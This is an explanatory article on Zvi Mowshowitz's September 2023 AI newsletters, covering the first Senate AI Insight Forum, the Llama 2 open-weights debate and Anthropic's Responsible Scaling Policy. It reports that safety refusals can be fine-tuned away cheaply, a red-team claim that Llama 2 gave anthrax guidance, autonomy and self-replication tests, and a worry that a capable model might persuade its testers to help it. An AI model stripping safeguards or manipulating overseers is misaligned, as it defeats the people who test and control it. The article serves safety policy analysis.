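# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter in September 2023: the Senate Insight Forum, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, DALL-E 3 and ChatGPT's vision and voice

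## The newsletter and its author in September 2023

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence in a newsletter called *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He has worked as a professional trader and a game designer, according to Clearer Thinking (2023), a podcast on which he was a guest that December. He is also a rationalist, a member of a loose online community that tries to improve human reasoning and that took up the dangers of advanced AI well before chatbots became popular. He publishes the newsletter on Substack, where *AI #27* appeared at the end of August 2023, and on a WordPress blog. LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, carries copies with readers' comments.

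In September 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was less than a year old. It ran on GPT-4 for paying users, and its main competitor in Mowshowitz's own use was Anthropic's Claude 2. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were both frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models of their time. That month, Senator Chuck Schumer convened the first of his AI Insight Forums, closed meetings on AI for US senators. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on which safeguards must be in place before it trains or deploys more capable models. OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 3 and then gave ChatGPT vision and a voice. Mowshowitz commented on all of this as it happened, in four weekly issues. *AI #29* was, by his count, the shortest weekly he had yet written.

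| Issue | Date | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| #28, "Watching and Waiting" | 7 September | An interview with Mustafa Suleyman of the AI company Inflection; the UK government's AI taskforce; a proposal for provably safe AI |
| *AI #29*, "Take a Deep Breath" | 14 September | Prompts that AI systems wrote for other AI systems; a quarrel with the critic Gary Marcus over what GPT-4 can do; the EU's AI Act |
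| #30, "Dalle-3 and GPT-3.5-Instruct-Turbo" | 21 September | DALL-E 3; an OpenAI model that plays good chess; a study of consultants using GPT-4; the Senate forum; Anthropic's policy |
| #31, "It Can Do What Now?" | 28 September | ChatGPT's vision and voice; Amazon's investment in Anthropic; a paper on facts that language models can recall in only one direction |

He also discussed the month's news on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, in a late-September episode titled *OpenAI, Amazon's Anthropic Investment, and the Roman Empire with Zvi Mowshowitz*.

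### How he builds an issue

Issues open with a few paragraphs on the state of things and a table of contents. In *AI #27*, Mowshowitz annotated the table's entries and bolded the sections he thought most important. The headings recur from week to week, ordered roughly from useful topics to frightening ones.

The first section, "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", covers the everyday usefulness of current AI systems, which Mowshowitz calls "mundane utility". Examples in #28 included moderating chat in the video game *Call of Duty* and getting help with writing. A companion section covers failures, such as when a judge asked Claude who he was and it made up a series of answers, apologising after each one. "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" covers fakes and spam, and "They Took Our Jobs" covers employment. The sections after these cover job vacancies, product launches and company news.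 In #30, he noted that OpenAI was recruiting a network of outside experts for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

The later sections turn to policy and danger. "The Quest for Sane Regulations" is about governments, "Rhetorical Innovation" is about the ways people argue about AI, and "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult" is about research on alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. Near the end Mowshowitz sorts the week's public statements under "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone", and he closes with jokes. In *AI #29* he added a section for people who openly favour a future in which AI replaces humanity. Its first entry was a talk on "AI succession" by the computer scientist Richard Sutton.

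Most items get between one sentence and a few paragraphs. The Senate forum and Anthropic's policy each got a short passage in #30, among dozens of other items. The items are quick reactions, and Mowshowitz sometimes admits this. In the same issue, he wrote that he had not had time to read all of a paper on AI agents in detail.

In #30, Mowshowitz discussed a complaint by Helen Toner, a policy researcher who then sat on OpenAI's board, about dividing the risks of AI into "short term" and "long term". He instead distinguishes mundane harms, meaning ordinary damage such as fraud or lost jobs, from existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. His terms have the advantage of not implying when the harm would happen. Some of the people he quotes expect superintelligence within five years, and they could hardly call extinction a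 long-term concern.

### Three problems

Mowshowitz gave the fullest statement of his outlook that month in #28, in a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. The two agree on a good deal. Mowshowitz wants everyone to be more intelligent and would welcome technology that made them so. He regards jobs as a cost, so he sees a machine that does the work for free as good news, though he adds that large numbers of people left idle or without income would be a danger that someone has to fix. He disagrees with Cowen about whether artificial intelligence will be like having more human intelligence. He expects smarter humans to go on caring about what he cares about, but does not expect this of machines.

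He then named three problems. He was optimistic about the first, social, political and economic disruption. He was pessimistic about alignment, and concluded that nobody should build systems more capable than humans until researchers know how to make them do what we want. The third problem was what happens in a world with many superintelligent systems, which he thought almost nobody was seriously trying to work out.

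The argument about this crowded world grants the optimists that researchers have solved alignment and that every system obeys its owner. It also assumes that superintelligent systems are widely available. A firm that lets its system decide will then outcompete one that waits for a human to approve each step. Scruples slow a system down, so owners who relax them gain an advantage. Owners who set their systems to acquire resources and copy themselves gain more, and some people will do this out of conviction even where it brings no advantage. Even though no system disobeys its owner, humans end up with little control over events, and Mowshowitz saw no reason to expect them to survive for long.

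The outcome depends on whether people could agree to hold back. Mowshowitz thought this would be far harder than today's coordination problems, such as commercial pressure on the AI companies or rivalry with China. He argued that anyone who believes we cannot solve the present problems should explain why the later ones would go better. A reader on LessWrong asked why a superintelligence that pursued humanity's considered wishes could not bargain with the others and keep people safe. It might, but somebody would first have to build that system and ensure it had enough power to bargain with, and Mowshowitz's scenario contains only systems that serve particular owners. His own argument is a few informal paragraphs without a model, so it supports a worry more than a forecast. He admitted that he had no solution.

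The same reasoning led him to oppose open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. He and many others in 2023 called them open source. A developer can fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of data, so that it refuses dangerous requests. But once the parameters are public, anyone can fine-tune the refusals away, which Mowshowitz estimated would take two days. He was not very worried about the open models then available, because he thought they did worse in practice than their test scores suggested and that none matched even GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4. He objected because of what would follow if developers kept releasing models this way.

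He also answered those who fear that controls on AI would require a surveillance state. He argued that if a technology is dangerous enough, the authorities must monitor either who gets access to it or what everyone does with it, and he predicted that restricting access would take away less freedom. Another reader replied that access could be restricted for only a few years, because engineers elsewhere would work out the methods and run them on ordinary hardware. That seems to me a fair point given his own premises, since he too expected other groups to want the technology badly.

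### From the "lull" to "so back"

Mowshowitz opened issue #28 by writing that AI was in a bit of a lull, a word he borrowed from Cowen. People who followed the field had got used to GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator Midjourney, and companies were adding functions and connections to other software relatively slowly. He counted this as part of a run of good news. Public understanding of the dangers had improved over the past half year, and interest in alignment and funding for it were growing quickly. In his view, the benefits of mundane utility dwarfed its costs, and mundane harms had turned out much lighter than almost anyone had expected. Capabilities were still advancing at a rate that alarmed him, but more slowly than he had feared.

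He expected the lull to end, probably because of Gemini, the model Google was preparing. He wrote that many people would keep dismissing AI as hype until something forced them to stop, "most likely Gemini". He remarked on how sceptical others were, quoting odds that gave Google a 25% chance of having the best model by the end of 2023 and 41% by the end of 2024. In #28 he called all of Google's existing generative AI products terrible, and two weeks later he wrote that only Gemini could solve the core problem with Bard, Google's chatbot. By #31 he thought Gemini was almost here.

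"We're so back," Mowshowitz wrote at the top of #31, after two weeks in which OpenAI had added or was about to add vision, voice, better image generation and web access to ChatGPT. A week earlier he would have advised everyone to pay for ChatGPT but would have understood a reader who found Claude 2 good enough. Now he thought that reader's case was much weaker. He was excited but, as usual, also afraid, and added that at some point such progress becomes "more of a we-all-die thing".

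In #30 Mowshowitz had specified that the lull was in "the rate of core capability improvements", while people's use of AI was still growing. By that standard, it is not obvious that the lull was over on 28 September. The change of mood was a response to products that let GPT-4 take in photographs and answer aloud. These features made it useful for many more things, but OpenAI had not released a more capable successor.

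### One item followed through: the consultants' study

Mowshowitz's discussion of one study in #30 shows how he works and where working quickly weakens the result. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Each consultant first did a task unaided as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after videos and documents giving an overview of how to write good prompts.

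About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a fictional company, in 18 steps from first ideas to a press release. Those using GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps, worked 25.1% faster and produced work more than 40% higher in quality than those without it. Mowshowitz repeated these figures but noted that the last meant 40% "on some scale". His caution was reasonable, because the gain depended on who marked the answers. Human graders gave an average of 4.1 without AI, about 5.7 with GPT-4 and nearly 5.9 with the overview as well. When GPT-4 did the marking, it gave the unaided consultants higher marks than the humans had, and the gain was only 17 to 19%. In the version published in *Organization Science* in 2026 under the same title, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the average gain by human marking is 32%.

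The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers deliberately made the spreadsheet look complete, but put details that changed the answer in the accompanying interviews. Even when given all the material, GPT-4 would argue persuasively for the wrong brand. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose correctly. With it, about 70% of those who had received no overview chose correctly, as did 60% of those who had received one.

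Mowshowitz correctly reported that people using AI did worse on this task, but he also asked readers to notice "that the overview session cut the damage by 43%", which is backwards. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that correct answers fell by 24 percentage points in the group with the overview and by 13 in the group without it. Mowshowitz probably swapped the two groups, since the more exact figures in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* as published are 24.5 and 13.9 points, and the smaller fall is 43% below the larger one. The mistake was easy to make because one expects training to help. Mollick (2023), one of the researchers, announced the results in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, but he gave only a range of 60 to 70% for consultants with AI and did not explain which group was which.

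BCG drew attention to the result in its own article on the experiment, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), which came out on 21 September, the same day as #30. The overview had covered GPT-4's limitations as well as prompting, and BCG found it puzzling that the consultants who received it still "did considerably worse on average". Perhaps the overview made them trust the tool more. On the shoe task it led them to copy more of GPT-4's output, which did no harm there, and on the brand task they finished in 30% less time than the control group, compared with 18% less for those with GPT-4 alone. However, the difference in correct answers between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level, and there was only one task of this kind, so the safe conclusion is that a short briefing did not help.

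Mowshowitz went on to argue that AI rarely misleads people so convincingly, that its usual failures are obvious nonsense, and that users would learn with experience when to be sceptical, so AI would stop being a handicap on most difficult tasks. His main evidence from the study for that last prediction was the supposed benefit of the overview. Without that evidence the prediction may still be true, because months of daily use differ from a few instructional videos, but the experiment did not test that.

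Some of his other comments on the study are sounder. He doubted that "centaurs", who divide a job between themselves and the AI, really differed from "cyborgs", who work with it at every step, and suggested a continuum. The study's abstract also places the two patterns along a spectrum. He thought that consulting was a favourable test for GPT-4 because so much of the work is clear formatting and telling clients what they should already have been doing. That is a fair reason for caution about applying the 40% figure to other professions.

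## The first Senate AI Insight Forum, 13 September 2023

Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, co-hosted the first AI Insight Forum with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 22 guests and more than 65 senators. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Bill Gates, as well as leaders of trade unions, the Writers Guild and civil rights groups. About 60% of the guests were prominent people from technology companies.

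Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough to deal with AI. In his prepared welcome, he gave the forum's purpose as "building a foundation for bipartisan AI policy that Congress can pass" (*Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*). He kept the press and the public out. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice, and then he and Rounds led a discussion while the other senators listened. The Democrat Elizabeth Warren complained that her colleagues were sitting there without asking any questions (Axios, *CEOs tell senators*, 2023). The Republican Josh Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" (Jalonick and O'Brien, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, 2023).

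In #30, eight days after the forum, Mowshowitz called the complaint about questions grandstanding, and he was content for the executives and advocates to have the time that senators would otherwise have used. He may well be right about the time, but Hawley's other objection, to the secrecy, is harder to dismiss. The public knows about the meeting only from prepared statements, remarks to reporters and leaks, and Mowshowitz had no better sources when he judged it.

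### What the guests said, and what Mowshowitz missed

Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and by his account every hand went up. But some guests wanted a new federal agency, while others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Musk said the industry needed "a referee". Several companies favoured licences for AI developers, which Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed. Gates talked about feeding the hungry. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher on algorithmic bias and the only academic invited, tried to turn the discussion to harms AI was already causing.

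In a short passage on the forum, Mowshowitz wrote that everyone agreed that "Something Must Be Done" but could not agree on what. He was happy that the parties were talking. He thought their concerns were limited to mundane harms, with each advocate pressing a particular cause, and he was disappointed to find "no sign that anyone involved noticed we might all die".

The news reports contradict that last remark, and most of them were a week old when he made it. Attendees told Jalonick and O'Brien that Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had raised existential risks. A person in the room, cited in Edgerton's *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (2023), said Musk had warned of risks to civilisation and told the senators to worry less about self-driving cars than about what he called deeper AI. He spoke of data centres large enough to see from space, with a level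 of intelligence that is hard to comprehend. Afterwards he told reporters that the chance of AI killing everyone was low but "above zero", according to SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023). In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, given outside the meeting, Schumer referred twice to "doomsday scenarios" that guests had brought up. VentureBeat also listed existential risk among the planned topics.

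So the claim is false as he wrote it, though a weaker version would have been defensible. Miller listed elections and deepfakes, high-risk applications, jobs, national security and privacy as the topics discussed, but not extinction. One senator who was present said that all but two of the speakers had repeated the message that the country should protect innovation and put safeguards in place. Schumer named the doomsday scenarios last, after bias and lost jobs. Some people in the room had plainly noticed that we might all die, but there is little evidence that this shaped the conversation. A week later, in #31, Mowshowitz himself put Senator Mitt Romney in his section on people who are worried about AI killing everyone.

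### Llama 2 and the two-days-later principle

The sharpest exchange was about Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had released that summer. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, said that engineers working for him had got the model to give detailed guidance on making anthrax as a weapon. Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris denied this, and said that in any case the model offered far more detail and help. Two senators later described the exchange, and one recalled that the meeting then moved straight on to the next speaker. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin recount how it felt to criticise Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg.

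Mowshowitz granted Zuckerberg that the current version was not known to be doing much practical damage, but he did not accept that a model is harmless because its information is available elsewhere. He wrote that people could in principle use email threads, or walk over to talk to their friends, to duplicate what Facebook does. His point was that a product that makes something much easier changes how many people do it.

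One LessWrong reader thought Llama 2 almost certainly had not made anthrax easier to produce, because Anthropic's chief executive had told Congress that his company's much stronger models could not yet reliably give such instructions. Another replied that gathering scattered information in one place helps people who are not very clever or patient. The accounts of the meeting do not mention anyone checking whether the model's guidance was correct.

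Mowshowitz's main argument, which he called the two-days-later principle, does not depend on the answer. It holds that whoever releases an open-weight model also releases, two days later, a version aligned only to its current user, because by then somebody will have fine-tuned the refusals away. He could now cite Llama 2, for which this cost $800 and took a few hours, well under two days.

The principle describes what a release amounts to, but not how dangerous it is, because a model stripped of its safeguards can do no more harm than its abilities allow. Mowshowitz conceded this when he wrote that one can make a "responsible" open model by making a bad one. His objection gets stronger as models improve. It also gives regulators a useful rule, which is to judge an open-weight model by what it can do without its safeguards.

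### The case for openness

Meta made the opposite case twice that month. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) said that people at Meta were not "zealots" about openness and that the company kept some of its work closed, but he gave four reasons for releasing models such as Llama 2. The first was national advantage. The next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi, and he thought it better for American companies, working with their government, to set the standard. Second, he said that Meta builds in safeguards, from the choice of training data to red-teaming and fine-tuning, and that cloud providers add filters. Third, he argued that open software is generally safer because more people look for its faults and share the fixes. Finally, he said that open models give more people access to the technology, which helps smaller businesses compete.

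The two-days-later principle applies to the safeguards. Zuckerberg said that the filtered systems are the ones "most people will actually use", which is probably true, but someone planning an attack would not use them. The comparison with open software has a similar weakness. When programmers fix a fault in a web server, its owners want the fix and install it, but a person who wants a model without refusals can keep the old copy. Outside scrutiny may still reveal faults that Meta can fix in its next model, so the argument has some force, though less than for ordinary software.

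The objection about safeguards doesn't affect the points about American leadership and access, which concern who benefits from the technology. Here the two sides differ mostly over timing. Zuckerberg promised to reconsider open releases if systems came close to superintelligence. Mowshowitz was not very worried about the open models of 2023 either, but he wanted developers to stop releasing models openly before it became a habit.

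Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September. NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate* quotes him arguing for the free exchange of ideas, publications, "open source code, and trained models". He also urged governments to agree on common standards for AI and described the merits of US-led frameworks, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Intelligence Committee Holds AI Hearing* (2023). Mowshowitz thought that LeCun was defending "the worst thing you can do" and had not addressed the reasons against it. LeCun had said that openness would help the country develop tools faster than its adversary, and Mowshowitz replied that the adversary knows how to copy and paste. His reply is strong if the advantage comes from the model itself, but weaker if it comes from the community of engineers who learn to build on it. Mowshowitz credited LeCun with supporting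 international safety standards and saying that some models should stay closed.

A week later he discussed a bolder argument from the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who had compared open-source AI to nuclear weapons. Horowitz argued that the world was dangerous when one country had the bomb and became safer once several had it and feared retaliation. Mowshowitz said he agreed that open-source AI was about as good for safety as giving nuclear weapons to everyone who wants one. The analogy looks badly chosen, since deterrence works between a few governments that can identify each other, while anyone can download an open-source model.

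### Polls, a pause and a limit on training

Mowshowitz wanted governments to act, and in #30 he cited a poll as evidence that the public would support them. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, had asked Americans about AI in September. He picked out a 67–14 majority on one question, which he called "rather extreme", and a 73–11 majority for holding AI companies liable. He warned that the questions were probably not entirely neutral, but he thought the results refuted the claim that the public will never care about the risks of AI. He also expected politicians who acted on those risks to gain popularity. The poll supports the first conclusion better than the second, because people can favour a proposal by a wide margin and still vote on other issues.

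He also answered two writers who wanted less intervention. Nora Belrose had argued against pausing AI development on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. She expected any realistic pause to be incomplete, badly run and temporary. She also thought that alignment was going well, partly because researchers can inspect and adjust an AI system in ways they cannot with a human or an animal. Mowshowitz called this a fundamental misunderstanding of the problem. He was especially sceptical of the claim that safety researchers need the best models. If the research does require today's best model, he argued, that model is unlikely to be sufficient, because researchers must eventually align far more capable ones. If it is sufficient, a slightly weaker model would probably do as well.

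The dilemma works against anyone who thinks that one particular generation of models will settle the matter. It is weaker against the view that researchers learn something from each generation that they need for the next, and so always want the newest. A reader on LessWrong objected, more practically, that if Mowshowitz believed alignment research could advance without cutting-edge models, he should report its progress every week, as he did with products.

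Mowshowitz had more in common with the investor Elad Gil, who described himself as a short-term optimist and a long-term "doomer" about AI. Gil thought it was too early to regulate, because existing law would cover most problems for now and slowing AI down would do immense economic damage. He would start with export controls and incident reporting and expand slowly. Mowshowitz wrote that this would be exactly his own position if he had no worries about extinction and did not expect superintelligence. He objected that Gil shared the long-term fear but never explained why the response could wait.

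In #31 he discussed a proposal that Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, had made to the House of Lords. Leahy wanted governments to cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total for a training run roughly measures how much computing went into a model. Leahy also wanted strict liability for developers and a worldwide "kill switch" to shut down deployed systems. Mowshowitz favoured sensible versions of all three, but he thought the cap too low now that GPT-4 existed. He also noted, against his own objection, that a cap has to fall over time to keep the same effect, because better data and algorithms let developers get more from the same computing, and that a law could exempt models that already exist.

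Leahy's colleague Andrea Miotti proposed that a single international body should do all research above such a threshold. Mowshowitz thought this would be the best arrangement if governments chose the threshold wisely. He thought the difficulty would be getting enough countries to join and then running the body competently.

### What came of the forums

Schumer held eight more forums by 6 December. The economist Tyler Cowen, a frequent opponent of Mowshowitz, attended the second, as did Max Tegmark, who had helped write that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause. The hosts introduced their own bill on the day they announced that session. Miller describes it as setting up a bug bounty programme and requiring reports on data sharing, financial regulation and military AI.

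The eighth forum, whose title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", covered the subject that Mowshowitz had found missing from the first. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) raised the pros and cons of releasing model weights, the push for superintelligent AI and how advanced systems will interact as people supervise them less. The last is close to the third of Mowshowitz's three problems. Schumer then gave each of the 17 participants thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", their probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence.

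Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, gave a figure in the double digits. He had also sent the senators a paper. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) says that the paper gave reasons to expect humans to lose control of the future to very capable systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. Several participants answered zero, and Russell told Miller that they were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in AI.

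After that session, nobody could have written that there was no sign of anyone noticing. But Miller lists only two senators besides the four hosts who attended any part of it, compared with more than 65 at the first forum, which had famous guests. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, but only if the leading developers changed their approach.

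The hosts left the drafting of laws to the Senate's committees, as they had always planned. In May 2024 they published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI. Schumer had said on the day of the first forum that one of its guests suggested that sum.

Congress was already divided in September 2023 over the question that followed the show of hands, and it is still arguing over it in December 2026. Jalonick and O'Brien reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a federal authority that would license high-risk AI systems and could audit some of them for harms first. Young, one of the forum's hosts, wanted Congress to act, but not "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require".

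## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 19 September 2023

Six days after the senators met, Anthropic put into effect version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of rules for itself. The policy dealt only with catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. Anthropic left bias, misinformation and other mundane harms to its existing work.

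Anthropic took the idea from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and from ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week later, describes the general form, in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve.

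### The safety levels

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Each level is a set of safeguards, and an "ASL-3 model" is one whose abilities call for the ASL-3 safeguards.

| Level | Abilities | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously incapable of catastrophe, like a chess program | None |
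| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use; Anthropic put Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security likely to stop any thief but a state, and costly even for a state to defeat; expert red-teaming that finds no risk of catastrophe |
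| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

A model reaches ASL-3 if it makes a deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely than it already is with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic started with the risk from biological weapons. A model also reaches ASL-3 if it passes half of a list of tasks it would need to master to copy itself and survive without human help. It passes a task if it succeeds once in ten tries, because an ability that appears a tenth of the time can probably be made much more reliable.

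Under the policy, a model is already ASL-3 if fine-tuning, tools or better prompts could give it either ability for less than 1% of the original training cost. Anthropic noted that this budget would almost certainly be enough to fine-tune away a model's refusals, so refusals don't affect its level. This is very close to Mowshowitz's two-days-later principle. Anthropic added that an ASL-3 model might never pass its red-teaming if the developer meant to release the parameters.

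Anthropic's central promise was to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe under these rules. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model and ASL-5 before training any ASL-4 model.

### One model through the steps

Suppose Anthropic plans a successor to Claude 2 with 30 times the effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing the same result would have required without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic must test after every fourfold increase, so it tests during training at 4 and 16 times Claude 2's level. It also tests every three months, in case better fine-tuning or tools have made the model more capable.

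At 4 units of effective compute, the model fails most of the autonomy tasks. At 16 units, it passes 60% of them, which triggers the alarm. Anthropic aimed for the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger begins. In the worst case, the model fell just short of triggering the alarm at 4 units, so the danger begins at about 24. The test at 16 still comes in time, and effective compute can grow by a factor of 1.5 before the danger begins if training continues during testing.

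If the ASL-3 security is ready, Anthropic switches it on, makes sure it has defined ASL-4, and continues training. If not, it stops training and investigates. If the alarm was false, Anthropic writes better tests and amends the policy before it resumes. If the model is close to ASL-3, Anthropic resumes training only when the security is ready. If the model has already passed ASL-3, Anthropic locks down the parameters immediately, and senior staff, including the chief executive, decide whether to delete them.

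If the security is in place and training finishes, leading experts then spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject before release, trying to get serious help from the model with all its safeguards running. Anthropic can release the model only if the experts fail. If someone later discovers that a model already on sale can pass the ASL-3 tests, Anthropic stops supplying it to new customers and checks existing uses for emergencies.

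### Mowshowitz's first reactions

Mowshowitz discussed the policy briefly in #30, two days after it took effect. He thought ASL-3 was the right threshold, as long as everyone understood that no patch could fix a model that had reached it. He guessed that a "4.5-level model" mostly would not count as ASL-3 and a "5-level model" mostly would, apparently using OpenAI's numbering. He noted that ASL-4 had no clear definition and no standards. He wrote that the policy seemed good as far as it went, but that it "punts on quite a lot of the most important questions".

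Mowshowitz's guess about when the ASL-3 safeguards would come was about right. Anthropic first activated them in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4.5 in February and GPT-5 in August. But Anthropic was acting as a precaution, so it is less certain whether the first models to get the safeguards met the definition of ASL-3. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) explained that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but it was unsure whether they had passed them.

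He returned to the subject in #31, after ARC Evals had published a graph of protections rising along with capabilities. If the graph were accurate, he wrote, "we would be in relatively good shape", but he did not believe the curves were straight lines. He argued that people who say they expect exponential growth still tend to plan for linear growth, and that keeping up with a true exponential would take a different kind of response and much more support. He added that the number of safety measures matters less than whether they work. He was relying on intuition and offered no measurements of either curve.

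In the same issue he agreed with Simeon Campos, a critic of the policies, that evaluations "can demonstrate danger, but cannot demonstrate safety". Getting a model to design a pathogen shows that it can, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester used the wrong method or looked for the wrong danger. Anthropic had conceded much of this in version 1.0, where it wrote that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a model can do. It included the early alarm and the 1% allowance to address this problem. They help against a tester's lack of skill, but not against a kind of danger that nobody thought to test for.

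Amazon had just agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which would get its computing from Amazon and offer Claude through Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic said its governance would not change. Mowshowitz thought Google had already made DeepMind move faster, as Microsoft had with OpenAI, so Anthropic's deal with a third large tech company "does not bode well for avoiding a race". Anthropic's new policy partly addressed the problem by requiring its contracts with distributors to impose the same or similar safety measures, but it had no provision against pressure from an investor to keep up with rivals.

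### The dispute over scaling policies

By late October other companies were preparing policies for a British summit on AI safety, and critics were asking whether the approach did more harm than good. In *AI #35*, Mowshowitz described a good outcome, in which the policies laid the groundwork for something stronger, and a bad one, in which they became "safetywashing", making dangerous development look respectable. He compared what the companies had offered to IOUs, writing that "Debts acknowledged are better than debts unacknowledged, but they remain unpaid."

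Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong*, went further and expected the framework to be harmful by default. He wanted AI developers to adopt the risk management already used in other industries. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the name because he thought it implied that scaling responsibly is possible and that a company should continue by default. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (Habryka and Greenblatt, 2023), he also complained that people were conflating the one real example, Anthropic's, with the ideal version ARC Evals had in mind.

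One defender of the policy, Evan Hubinger, worked at Anthropic. He welcomed the campaign for a pause in AI development because it built public support, but thought it lacked any coherent policy. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) offered scaling policies as the concrete first step that the campaign was missing, because they let development continue only as long as the evaluations allow. The campaigners could reply that a company that writes its own tests, and can rewrite them, has not given anyone else the power to stop it.

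In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) argued that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced risk, because it made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if those measures came too slowly. He did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, since some developers would never adopt them. METR likewise expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

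Anthropic's later experience supports the point about urgency. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that check what goes into and comes out of a model and block dangerous content. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is a company's account of its own policy, but the ASL-3 safeguards do exist. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would eventually force Anthropic to pause, but a prediction market Habryka set up on the question stood at about 0% by April 2026.

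### The closer reading

In #36, in early November 2023, Mowshowitz admitted that he "did not do a sufficiently close analysis" in his comments on Anthropic's policy, and promised one or more separate posts. The main one, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (Mowshowitz, 2023), goes through version 1.0 of the policy clause by clause and is a far better guide to his view than the remarks in #30 and #31.

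He found more to praise than he had in September. He singled out the security commitments, the admission that fine-tuning can remove refusals, and above all the promise to arrange the company's finances so that it could pause. Still, he thought the policy was closer to a responsible *deployment* policy, because only its limits on release, not those on training, had real force.

Habryka's argument for this was that Anthropic mostly had to improve its security before training further, and it could do that whenever it liked, regardless of the model's capabilities, so no test result would stop it for long. This is a fair reading of the rules for ASL-3. The rules for ASL-4 might have been much harder to meet, since Anthropic warned that higher levels could require evidence of safety that was "generally not possible today". But Anthropic had not yet written them, which is why the IOU mattered so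 much.

Mowshowitz also distrusted the safety buffer. Testing at every fourfold increase, with a sixfold margin, works only if abilities grow smoothly, which he did not think was safe to assume. In the example above, a model that suddenly gained a dangerous ability at 10 would have had it for some time before the test at 16. If a model did get past the buffer, he thought changing the numbers and carrying on would be no use, because the theory behind them would have failed. He thought Anthropic should then assume that every model was one level more dangerous than its tests showed.

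If a released model turned out to be more capable than anyone had thought, Anthropic planned to stop new sales and assess the existing uses. Mowshowitz wanted a quicker response. He would withdraw the model immediately, restore the previous one and meet to discuss it afterwards, even though some of the alarms would be false. He also worried about dangers during testing, when a very capable model might persuade the people working with it to help it.

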